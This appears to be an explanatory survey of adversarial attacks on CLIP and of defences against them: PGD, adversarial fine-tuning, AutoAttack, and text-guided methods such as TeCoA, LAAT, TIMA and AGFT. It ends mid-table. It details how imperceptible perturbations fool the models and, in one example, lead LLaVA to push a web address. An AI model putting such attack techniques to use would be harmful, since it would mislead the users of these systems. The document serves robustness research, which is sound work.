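# Training vision-language models to resist adversarial images: text guidance and learned prompts

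## How image perturbations fool CLIP, and how defences are trained and scored

Vision-language models process images and text together. Most research on fooling them uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP scores how well each caption in a list fits an image, so people can use it to classify images into any categories they can name. Developers have also built its image encoder into larger systems such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe images and answer questions about them.

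Changing a photograph by amounts too small to see can make CLIP choose the wrong caption. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports that, across 16 image datasets, CLIP classified 65.6% of the unaltered images correctly and 0.35% of the attacked ones. Larger systems built on CLIP have the same weakness. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows LLaVA responding to an attacked photograph of a busy street with an invitation to visit a web address instead of a description.

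Researchers have tried to remove this weakness through training, and many of them use text because CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder. Some retrain the image encoder with text as the target. Others leave the model unchanged and learn a better prompt, the wording that surrounds the class name. A few think the defence should not use text at all. Researchers support these approaches mostly with accuracy figures, which depend heavily on the strength of the attack and the choice of test images.

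### How CLIP picks a class

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder f turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder g turns text into a vector of the same length. These vectors, called embeddings, are all in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pulled the embeddings of true pairs together and pushed those of all the false pairings apart.

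Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both vectors to length one, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

To classify an image, one writes a sentence for every candidate class, usually "a photo of a [class]", and picks the class whose sentence has the highest similarity to the image. The wording has some effect. Captions on the internet are rarely a single word, and Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet, the standard dataset of 1,000 object classes, by using this template instead of the bare class name. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities:

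pⱼ = exp(sⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ), where sⱼ = cos(f(x), g(tⱼ))

Here x is the image, tⱼ is the sentence for class j, and τ is the temperature, a small number that enlarges the differences between similarities. CLIP learned τ during training, starting from 0.07, with a minimum of 0.01.

Suppose the photograph shows a dog, the candidates are dog, cat and bee, and the temperature is 0.01. The similarities below are made up, but CLIP does the same calculation.

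| Class | Similarity, clean image | Probability | Similarity, attacked image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.28 | 98.0% | 0.23 | 4.7% |
| cat | 0.24 | 1.8% | 0.26 | 93.6% |
| bee | 0.22 | 0.2% | 0.22 | 1.7% |

Dividing by the temperature of 0.01 turns the clean similarities into 28, 24 and 22. Since exp(28) is about 55 times exp(24), dog gets nearly all the probability. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give roughly 34%, 33% and 32%. The attack changes only the image, so the three text embeddings stay the same. It lowers the dog similarity by 0.05 and raises the cat similarity by 0.02, and CLIP now gives cat about as high a probability as it gave dog before.

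### Attacking within a budget

An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the encoder receives these values divided by 255. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any one value may change. With ε = 1/255, the attacker may move each value one level up or down, and with ε = 4/255, up to four levels. Although each change is small, the attacker may change all 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, moving each in whichever direction does the most harm.

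Changing each pixel by at most one intensity level (1/255) is enough to sharply reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) reports results for this perturbation size on nine datasets. Accuracy falls from 87.4% to 1.0% on Oxford Pets. Even on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects where CLIP holds up best, it falls from 85.7% to 14.7%.

The usual way to find such a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. It works on the model's loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the right class. In the dog example the loss is 0.02 on the clean image and 3.07 on the attacked one. PGD climbs from the first figure to the second in small steps:

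1. Add to every colour value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Run the image through the model, compute the loss, and work backwards to find, for each value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that now lies more than ε from the original, or outside the range of valid colours. This is the "projection".
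5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and y for the right class, one round is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)) )

Suppose one of an image's 150,528 values starts at 100, with a budget of two levels and a step of one. The random start moves it to 100.6. If raising the value increases the loss, the first step takes it to 101.6 and the second to 102.6, which the projection cuts back to 102. If the direction then reverses because the other values have also changed, the next step lowers it to 101.

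All this assumes a "white-box" attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker also has to choose a prompt, because the loss depends on the text embeddings. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) found in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* that the attack was nearly always strongest when it used the defender's own prompt.

### Training on attacked images

The main defence is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

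min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss for an image x with label y. Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to minimize that worst-case loss on average over the training data. If training could drive the worst-case loss close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images using PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. The attack has to start afresh for each batch because adversarial examples are fitted to the weights they were computed against, and those weights have since changed.

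For CLIP, the loss inside the brackets can be the loss from the dog example, computed against a sentence for every class in the training set. TeCoA, the first method to apply adversarial fine-tuning to zero-shot CLIP, uses this loss with ImageNet's class names.

The inner part makes training slow because every PGD step needs a full run through the encoder and back. An attack of K steps makes training take about K + 1 times as long. Timings by Cui and colleagues on ImageNet fit this well. One pass over the data took 24 minutes with TeCoA and 91 minutes with FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues. TeCoA's original recipe used two PGD steps, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), and FARE uses ten. If Cui and colleagues kept the original recipe, TeCoA needed three runs per image and FARE needed eleven, a ratio of 3.7, which is close to the measured time ratio of 3.8. FARE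 makes up for its slower passes by going over the data twice instead of ten times.

Schlarmann and colleagues, however, estimate that their fine-tuning took only about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP, which largely explains why nearly everyone in this field starts from a trained CLIP model.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model gets right. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. They attribute the drop to the more complicated boundary that a robust classifier needs between classes. The boundary has to stay clear of a whole box around each data point instead of just separating the points, and it takes a larger network to represent. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the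 networks learned to give every image the same label.

Fine-tuning can do more damage to CLIP than to a ten-class network, because CLIP is valued for working on classes it wasn't trained on. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that a loss built on ImageNet's class names uses no other text, so the image embeddings may drift badly relative to all other text. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025), a synthesis of eight papers, reports that standard adversarial training of CLIP on ImageNet raised robustness there, but accuracy collapsed on 15 other datasets. Better methods reduce the loss of accuracy without eliminating it. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, seven differently fine-tuned encoders averaged between 49.2% and 59.6% accuracy on clean images, against 65.6% for the original.

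### What to train, and what to test on

Nothing in the min-max formula says that θ has to be the weights of the image encoder. Three choices are common.

Adversarial fine-tuning updates CLIP's weights, usually with the text encoder frozen. This produces a robust encoder, as opposed to CLIP's original, standard encoder. It changes more of the model than the other defences do and takes the most compute.

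A second option, adversarial visual prompting, keeps both encoders unchanged and learns a pattern of pixel values to add to every input image.

The third method also freezes both encoders and learns the prompt. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors, which need not correspond to real words, and the text encoder receives these followed by the class name. In the version by Li and colleagues, each vector has 512 entries, so a prompt of 16 vectors has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 63 million in CLIP's basic text encoder alone. All classes can share one prompt, or each class can have its own, which multiplies the count by the number of classes and requires more training images. Training is the same min-max game as before, except that the outer step changes the prompt. Many of these experiments, including Li and colleagues', start from a robust encoder, so not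 all of the robustness they report comes from the prompt.

(Defences that act only at test time, for example by cleaning up each incoming image, also exist and are a different approach.)

Researchers can then test a defence in three ways. The easiest test uses the same dataset for training and testing. For example, they might train the defence on some images from a flower collection and test it on held-out images of the same species. Researchers often make this harder by allowing only a few training images per class. Li and colleagues used 1, 4 or 16 images per class, or the full training set.

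The next test uses unseen datasets. A model trained on ImageNet classifies images from another collection, such as aircraft models, satellite photographs or restaurant dishes, using sentences written for that collection's classes and no further training. Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" to mean this, although the term in computer vision had usually referred to unseen classes. Defences that learn a separate prompt for each class cannot be tested this way, because they have no prompt for a new class. Nor can defences that use a classification layer with a fixed list of outputs.

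Some datasets described as unseen resemble the training data more than others. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Cui and colleagues count it among their 15 zero-shot datasets, while Li and colleagues treat it as the training classes in a different style. Accuracy also varies widely among the datasets being averaged. In Cui and colleagues' paper, TeCoA's robust accuracy is 69% on STL-10, which has ten everyday classes, and 2% on a dataset of aircraft models.

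In the last test, the model is trained on some classes of a dataset and tested on the rest. The images come from the same source, so a drop in accuracy is more likely due to the new class names than to a change in image style. This test is especially useful for learned prompts, which may work only with the class names used in training.

The choice of test images can reverse the ranking of methods. Li and colleagues adversarially trained a plain classification layer on ImageNet. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, it had the best robust accuracy on ImageNet of the methods they compared, 12.9% against 10.3% for hand-written prompts with no training. On sketches of the same classes, the layer scored 5.1% and the hand-written prompts 7.2%.

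### Scoring a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of images the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Images it misclassified before the attack count as failures, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The figure also means little unless the attack budget is stated. When Cui and colleagues trained and tested TeCoA at several budgets, its robust accuracy was 38% at 1/255, 26% at 2/255 and 14% at 4/255.

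Robust accuracy depends just as much on the attacker's skill. It is the share of images for which one particular attack found no perturbation that fools the model, and a better attack may find one. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. Every published robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true value, which may be much lower.

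Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, gave two reasons why PGD can leave the limit loose. First, with a fixed step size, the loss often stops rising after a few rounds, and extra steps add little. Second, when a model puts nearly all its probability on the right class, the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. A defence can cause this second problem by accident if it multiplies all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. PGD was ineffective against one published defence, but worked much better once Croce and Hein had divided the model's scores by a constant. CLIP's temperature is a scale factor of this kind.

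Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

Two of them are versions of an improved PGD. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One version keeps the usual loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences. In its basic form, this ratio is the right class's score minus the best wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with the sign changed. The clean dog image, with scores 28, 24 and 22, gives −4/6, or −0.67. The attacked image, with 23, 26 and 22, gives 3/4. A positive value means that the model is wrong, and multiplying every score by a thousand would change neither result. The new loss seems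 to matter more than the improved steps. Across the models in Croce and Hein's comparison, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best ordinary PGD with the usual loss, 54.0% with the improved steps and the usual loss, and 48.5% with the improved steps and the new loss.

The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, but in a different way. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model up to 5,000 times per image without using gradients, so a defence that only hides its gradients does not protect against it.

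Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and it remains a popular benchmark. Work on CLIP does not always meet that minimum. The figures in Fu's survey come from PGD with ten steps. Cui and colleagues used only the two improved PGD attacks from AutoAttack's four, with 20 steps each instead of 100. Both choices save computing time but can make a defence look more robust than it is.

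Even the full set of AutoAttack attacks runs the same way against every model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack and also repeats an older recommendation to perform adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, including any learned prompt.

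## The view that class names should guide the retraining of the image encoder

Adversarial fine-tuning moves the embedding of each attacked image towards a target, and researchers disagree about what that target should be. The oldest proposal for CLIP is the text embedding of the image's class name. Its supporters argue that CLIP can recognise new categories only because its image embeddings match its text embeddings. Ordinary adversarial training breaks this match, and using text embeddings as targets should preserve it.

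### Why the target should be text

In ordinary adversarial training, a developer adds a new classification layer to the image encoder and trains the two together on attacked images. The layer has one row of weights for each class, and the network classifies an image as a dog when the image's embedding fits the dog row best. Because these rows start at arbitrary values and change during training, the encoder can put dogs anywhere in the embedding space as long as the dog row ends up in the same place. That place need not be near the text encoder's embedding of "a photo of a dog". The finished network may resist attacks on its training classes, but it can no longer recognise other classes from text descriptions. Xu and Sun describe the result as a collapse of the joint embedding space.

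Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed a simple repair, which they called text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. It uses CLIP's own text embeddings in place of the learned rows. For an image x of class y, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(t_y)) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(tₖ)) / τ) ]

This is the loss from the dog example, computed on the attacked image x + δ against the sentences for all the training classes. The text encoder stays frozen, so training changes only the image encoder f, and every g(tₖ) stays where the original CLIP put it. The loss falls when the embedding of an attacked photograph of a dog moves back towards the embedding of the "dog" sentence.

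Freezing the text encoder is also a reason to expect robustness on classes outside the training set. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; not the Li, Guan and colleagues who studied prompts) explains why with a small example. Suppose training has taught a network to place attacked pictures of tables and lions near the words "table" and "lion". The text encoder puts "chair" close to "table" and "tiger" close to "lion", so attacked pictures of chairs and tigers should also land near the right words.

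Mao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in this way on ImageNet. Robust accuracy, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, rose by more than 31 points. They also compared fine-tuning with visual prompts. Fine-tuning did better with text guidance, but visual prompts did better without it. This is the result to expect if the argument is right, because fine-tuning can change every weight in the encoder. It can therefore do more than a visual prompt to damage the encoder's match with text when nothing protects that match, and more to improve robustness when something does.

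TeCoA is now mainly a baseline, and its original training recipe is out of date. Schlarmann and colleagues got clearly better results from the same loss by using a different optimizer, along with the longer attack and fewer passes they used for FARE. The original result has held up, though. In *AGFT*, Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) retrained TeCoA at a budget of 1/255 and tested it on ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The training raised robust accuracy from the original CLIP's 6.2% to 38.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 66.2% to 56.9%. Against a budget of 4/255, the same model classified only 6.8% of attacked images correctly.

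Later methods try to recover the lost clean accuracy or to hold up against larger perturbations. All of them still use class names.

### Staying close to the original model

In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) blamed the lost accuracy on overfitting. They trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 classes. Across 16 datasets, TeCoA's average clean accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 60.0% for the original CLIP. The encoder's weights moved further from their starting values throughout training, and they moved more with attacked images than with clean ones.

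Their method, PMG-AFT, runs a frozen copy of the original CLIP next to the model in training and adds two terms to the loss:

L = L_TeCoA + α · KL(P_adv ‖ P_orig) + β · KL(P_adv ‖ P_clean)

Each P is a list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The model in training produces P_adv from the attacked image and P_clean from the unaltered one. The frozen copy produces P_orig from the same attacked image. Wang and colleagues set both α and β to 1.

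Average robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 rose from TeCoA's 27.0% to 32.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 47.0% to 55.7%. Adding only one new term, the comparison with the frozen copy, raised clean accuracy to 58.3% but robust accuracy to just 28.4%. Adding the other, the comparison between attacked and clean images, then raised robust accuracy by more than three points but lowered clean accuracy slightly.

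The frozen copy also receives the attacked image, which is a little odd. The two models are identical at the start of training, so whatever fools one fools the other, and the loss then pulls the model towards a wrong answer. This seems to do little harm when the perturbations are tiny, but it may do more when they are larger. When Cui and colleagues trained and tested at 4/255, PMG-AFT reached 6.7% robust accuracy and TeCoA 14.8%, although PMG-AFT was ahead at 1/255 and 2/255. Wang and colleagues had found PMG-AFT ahead at all three perturbation sizes on the few datasets they sampled, so the disagreement may also come from the training data or the settings.

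### Class names that lie too close together

Li and colleagues found a different fault: the text targets are too close together. The cosine similarity between the text embeddings of CIFAR-100's class names averaged between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the version of CLIP. The wording of the prompt was not the cause, since random sentences from Wikipedia also had similar embeddings.

This similarity between text embeddings does no harm on clean images, because CLIP only has to find the most similar sentence, but it helps an attacker. At a similarity of 0.76, two text embeddings are about 40 degrees apart. An image embedding that sits exactly on the correct class's text embedding has to turn only 20 degrees before the wrong one is equally close. At a similarity of 0.2, it would have to turn 39 degrees.

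To see whether this matters in training, Li and colleagues adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with CLIP's text embeddings as fixed targets. After 200 passes over the data, it was still far less accurate than the same network trained with artificial targets spread as widely as possible. But artificial targets cannot replace text, because they have no meaning, so there is no way to work out where the target for a new class should be.

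The solution in their method, LAAT, is to spread the text embeddings out while keeping their arrangement. One can picture the embeddings as towns clustered around the North Pole:

1. Average all the class embeddings to find the centre of the cluster, and rotate the sphere so that this centre lies at the pole.
2. Measure each embedding's angle φ from the pole, and call the largest one φ₀.
3. Replace each φ with 90° · φ/φ₀, which moves every town south along its own meridian until the farthest one reaches the equator.
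4. Rotate everything back.

If φ₀ is 40 degrees, an embedding at 20 degrees moves to 45. The expansion stops at the equator because the meridians converge again beyond it, and embeddings from opposite sides would end up close together. For one version of CLIP, the expansion lowered the average similarity from 0.76 to 0.20. New classes go through the same steps with the value of φ₀ from training.

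LAAT also changes the loss. Earlier methods with fixed targets maximized an image's similarity to the right target. LAAT instead uses cross-entropy, which only requires the right target to be the closest one. TeCoA also uses cross-entropy, but with a temperature, which LAAT omits. LAAT adds a smoothness term that keeps the embeddings of the clean and attacked versions of an image similar. Because this term does not depend on the labels, Li and colleagues expected it to help with unseen classes.

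They tested each part on tasks with five unseen classes, where guessing gives 20%, at a budget of 8/255. With CLIP's unmodified text embeddings, robust accuracy was 27.9%. Expansion raised it to 32.7%, cross-entropy to 37.7% and the smoothness term to 40.1%. Without any text, using artificial targets and one example image for each new class, robust accuracy was 32.8%. That last comparison is some of the more direct evidence that the meaning in the text embeddings contributes to robustness.

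At the same budget, after training on ImageNet, LAAT correctly classified 41% of attacked STL-10 images and TeCoA 1.5%. The gap is not all due to the text targets, because LAAT takes only the text embeddings from CLIP and trains a separate image network with a recipe designed for robust vision transformers.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, later compared LAAT and TeCoA after training both on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255. Both scored about 28% against attacks of that size, but LAAT's clean accuracy was almost three points lower. LAAT did better only against larger attacks, scoring 10.3% at 4/255 compared with TeCoA's 4.0%. Wider spacing therefore seems worthwhile mainly against large perturbations.

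Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *TIMA* that LAAT's expansion damages the relationships it is meant to preserve. In CLIP's original text embeddings, "cat" is noticeably closer to "dog" than to "truck", and they found that expansion blurs such differences. In their tests, LAAT's clean accuracy was 47.8%, six points below TeCoA's.

TIMA therefore trains the text embeddings to spread them apart, instead of keeping the text targets frozen. One term in the loss grows as two class embeddings get closer together. Another grows as the class probabilities of clean images under the new text embeddings move away from those under the original ones.

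On the image side, TIMA adds a margin to increase the lead, which is the image's similarity to the right class minus its similarity to the closest wrong one. In the dog example, the lead is 0.04 on the clean image and −0.03 on the attacked one. Ma and colleagues trained TeCoA at 1/255 and found that the further drop in the lead under larger attacks stayed roughly constant throughout training. A model that learns a larger lead at 1/255 should therefore keep some of it at 8/255. TIMA subtracts the margin, 0.1, from the right class's similarity before computing the loss.

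The required lead depends on how similar the two class names are. Ma and colleagues describe it as larger for similar classes, which are the easiest to confuse, but their formula as printed makes it smaller. The formula requires a lead of 0.1 over a clearly different class and only 0.02 over one whose text similarity is 0.8.

TIMA still performed well in tests. After training at 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, it averaged 32.7% robust accuracy at that budget, compared with 28.0% for TeCoA. At 8/255, it averaged 21.7%, compared with 8.4% for TeCoA and 11.7% for LAAT. Its clean accuracy of 59.3% was also the highest of the methods compared. The margin accounts for most of the gain at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, TeCoA scored 7.1%, TeCoA with the margin 31.6%, and the full method 32.5%. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the full method did slightly worse than TeCoA with the margin.

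When Ma and colleagues trained TIMA only on clean images, it still scored 11.7% under PGD at 1/255, against 0.9% for TeCoA. They take this as a sign that the method makes the model fundamentally more robust. The result deserves some suspicion, because Croce and Hein showed that a loss that changes the spread of a model's scores can also make PGD less effective, and the averages given here all come from PGD.

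### Keeping attention on the object

Yu and colleagues first examined what an attack changes inside the encoder. CLIP's vision transformer divides an image into patches, 49 of them in the version they used, and computes a vector for each patch before combining them into one embedding. Multiplying each patch's vector by the text embedding of the right class gives one number per patch. These numbers form a map, which Yu and colleagues call text-guided attention, of where in the image the model finds that class. In their examples, the map for a clean photograph of a dog is brightest on the dog's head. After an attack too small to see, the bright area moves to the background or another object, or disappears.

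Their first method, TGA-ZSR, which they presented at a conference in 2024, trains the encoder to keep the map in place:

L = L_TeCoA + α · ‖A(x + δ) − A_orig(x)‖ + β · ‖A(x) − A_orig(x)‖

A is the map from the model being trained, and A_orig is the map from a frozen copy of the original CLIP. The first added term compares A for the attacked image with A_orig for the clean image. The second compares A with A_orig, both for the clean image. Unlike in PMG-AFT, the frozen copy never receives an attacked image.

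The original maps are sometimes wrong, even on clean images. Comp-TGA, the 2026 extension, therefore computes a second map from the sentence "This is not a photo of a [class]", which is supposed to pick out the background. It subtracts each value in this map from 1 and multiplies the result, patch by patch, by the original map. A patch then counts only if it matches the class and not the background.

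Yu and colleagues trained all the methods on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 and averaged the results over 16 datasets:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 45.8% | 28.1% | 26.6% | 14.2% |
| LAAT | 43.1% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.6% | 32.5% | 30.8% | 19.6% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.4% | 42.1% | 30.8% | 11.5% |
| Comp-TGA | 55.4% | 44.5% | 31.4% | 15.2% |

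The improvement in clean accuracy is large, but the improvement in robustness depends almost entirely on the test. Comp-TGA leads PMG-AFT by 12 points under PGD and by less than one under AutoAttack. At 2/255, PMG-AFT leads by more than four points. Yu and colleagues also used different values of α and β for the AutoAttack test, so those results come from different trained models than the others.

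Yu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, against which Comp-TGA scored 42.4%. This was probably far from the worst case, since AutoAttack had brought the score down to 31.4%, though with different weights. They acknowledge that the gain against AutoAttack is limited and that their adaptive attacks may need more work.

Steadier attention under attack may also not be why the method works. Training with the TeCoA loss alone gave 29.5% robust accuracy under PGD. Adding the term for attacked images raised it by 1.2 points, and adding the term for clean images raised it by another 13.8. Nearly all the benefit came from keeping the model's behaviour on clean images close to the original CLIP's, which is similar to the idea behind PMG-AFT.

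The method still depends on text. When Yu and colleagues replaced the text-guided maps with maps from Grad-CAM, a common technique for showing which parts of an image affect a network's output, robust accuracy fell to 29.5% and clean accuracy to 45.0%. A text-guided map records how well each patch of an image matches the image's class name, so keeping the map fixed comes close to keeping the match between image and class name fixed.

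### Replacing the single right answer

All the methods so far include a loss term with one right answer for each image. If the label is "dog", "cat" and "bee" are equally wrong. In the original CLIP, a photograph of a dog is usually more similar to "cat" than to "bee". Cui and colleagues argue that training with single labels removes these finer distinctions, and that CLIP relies on them to recognise unseen classes.

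Their method, AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning), removes the labels. The original CLIP first classifies the clean image, and its probabilities for all the class names become the target for the attacked version:

L = −Σⱼ pⱼ · log qⱼ

Here pⱼ is the original model's probability for class j on the clean image, and qⱼ is the probability for class j on the attacked image from the model being trained. The attack maximizes the same loss. For the dog photograph, the target is 98.0% dog, 1.8% cat and 0.2% bee. The method works even though the target often gives the wrong class the highest probability, since the original CLIP misclassifies about four in ten ImageNet images.

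Cui and colleagues then flatten the target. The original probabilities reflect how similar an image is to each sentence and how confident CLIP is overall, and the researchers see no reason for a robust model to copy the confidence. The model in training uses a temperature τ of 1/180, and the target uses a higher temperature of τ/γ, where γ is 0.4. The dog's target becomes roughly 94% dog, 5% cat and 1% bee, which keeps the classes in the same order but gives cat and bee more weight. Much smaller values of γ made the target too flat, and robustness dropped sharply.

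After training on ImageNet at 1/255, AGFT reached 46.6% robust accuracy under PGD and 61.4% clean accuracy, compared with TeCoA's 38.5% and 56.9%. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from the soft targets, since AGFT still reached 45.1% without flattening and with CLIP's usual temperature. Cui and colleagues also compared each model's five most likely classes with those of the original CLIP on clean images. The overlap, measured as the number of classes in both lists divided by the number in either, was 62% for AGFT and 48% for TeCoA.

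AGFT keeps a smaller lead under AutoAttack. It scored 42.8% and TeCoA 37.0%, so the lead shrank from eight points under PGD to just under six. Its lead over GLADIATOR, a 2025 method and the closest competitor under PGD, shrank from three points to one. When training and testing both used 4/255, AGFT scored 21.3% under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR 19.8% and TeCoA 13.2%. AGFT takes slightly longer to train than TeCoA, at 26 minutes for each pass over ImageNet compared with 23. PMG-AFT took 34 minutes and TGA-ZSR 40.

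As a side effect, the model's probabilities become hard to interpret. AGFT's average confidence on clean images is 24%, while the original CLIP's is 64%. Anyone who rejects predictions below a fixed confidence would have to choose a new threshold.

### Whether class names tie the model to its training classes

One objection is that a list of 200 or 1,000 class names covers very little of what CLIP can recognise. A model trained to match attacked images to those names may become robust on those classes but worse at everything else.

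There is good evidence that this can happen. When Cui and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet, its clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from the original CLIP's 59.5% to 71.0%. Its average on the other 14 datasets fell from 66.7% to 53.9%, which is lower than TeCoA's. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, the method's settings were designed for Tiny-ImageNet and do not suit ImageNet. That may well be the cause, but it also means that the balance between accuracy on the training classes and accuracy on other classes is sensitive to these settings.

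Supporters of class names have two replies. The first is the table-and-lion argument that new names gain robustness from their neighbours in the text space, which LAAT's tests against artificial targets support. The second is that the labels cause more of the damage than the names do, and the results of the later methods fit this quite well. The largest improvements on clean images came from terms that don't use labels as targets, such as PMG-AFT's comparison with the frozen copy and Comp-TGA's clean-image term. AGFT uses no labels and shows little sign of overfitting to ImageNet. Its clean accuracy there is 60.1%, almost the same as the original CLIP's, and its average on the other 14 datasets is 61.4%.

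This reply raises a problem for the view it is meant to support, because if the improvement comes from copying the original model, class names may not be needed either. Schlarmann and colleagues report that FARE, which uses no text, keeps clean accuracy on unseen datasets close to the original model's, though it is slightly less robust than TeCoA.

Copying the original model's probabilities also doesn't help equally on all kinds of images. AGFT's clean accuracy is well above TeCoA's on everyday objects, food and cars. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, the original CLIP scores 45.4%, TeCoA 27.2% and AGFT 25.1%. On DTD, a collection of textures, AGFT scores 33.4%, slightly below TeCoA. LAAT also does worse on some kinds of images. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 41% on STL-10's everyday objects but under 5% on textures and on scenes, which Li and colleagues attribute to how different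 those images are from ImageNet. ImageNet's class names are nearly all names of objects and animals, so their probabilities give little information about whether a surface is woven or cracked, or whether a field is pasture or cropland. Some researchers have turned to full captions for that reason.

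## The view that full captions and descriptions teach more robustness than class names

One photograph in ImageNet shows a small black dog with a red collar, standing on grass beside a pond full of ducks. Its label names only the dog. An attack guided by that label only has to push the image's embedding away from the word for the dog, regardless of the pond and the ducks. A model trained on such attacks learns to resist one narrow kind of error. On this view, training on attacks that push the image away from a full description would cover more kinds of error, and the robustness would carry over better to textures, scenes and other things that ImageNet's labels leave out.

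*Quality Text, Robust Vision* supports this with measurements on 10,000 ImageNet images. The researchers attacked each image in several ways, then measured how similar the attacked image was to the class-name sentence and to a detailed caption.

| What the attack moves away from | Similarity to class name | Similarity to caption |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Class name (as in TeCoA) | 0.120 | 0.203 |
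| Caption | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Original image embedding (as in FARE) | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Original image embedding and caption | 0.171 | 0.091 |

The class-name attack and the caption attack each mainly damage the match with their own target and leave much of the match with the other in place. The table shows that the attacks differ, but only training on them can show which kind teaches more robustness.

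### Writing a caption for every image

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* uses a training method called quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning (QT-AFT). Before training, the vision-language model InternVL-2.5-8B generates a caption for every ImageNet image. The prompt specifies a detailed description within 50 words because CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

The loss has two parts:

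L = ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² − λ · log [ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(t)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x + δ), g(tⱼ)) / τ) ]

The first part comes from FARE and uses no text. It measures how far the attacked image's embedding lies from f₀(x), the embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image. The second part looks like TeCoA's loss, but t is the image's own caption, and the sum runs over the captions of all 128 images in the batch instead of over class names. The weight λ is 10. PGD raises this loss in ten steps at a budget of 4/255, which pushes the image's embedding away from f₀(x) and towards other images' captions.

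After two passes over ImageNet, the researchers tested the model on 16 other datasets with AutoAttack's two improved PGD attacks, also at 4/255. They trained a version with class names in place of captions as well, which makes it possible to see what each ingredient adds:

| Training | Clean, 16 datasets | Robust, 16 datasets | Robust, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
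| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
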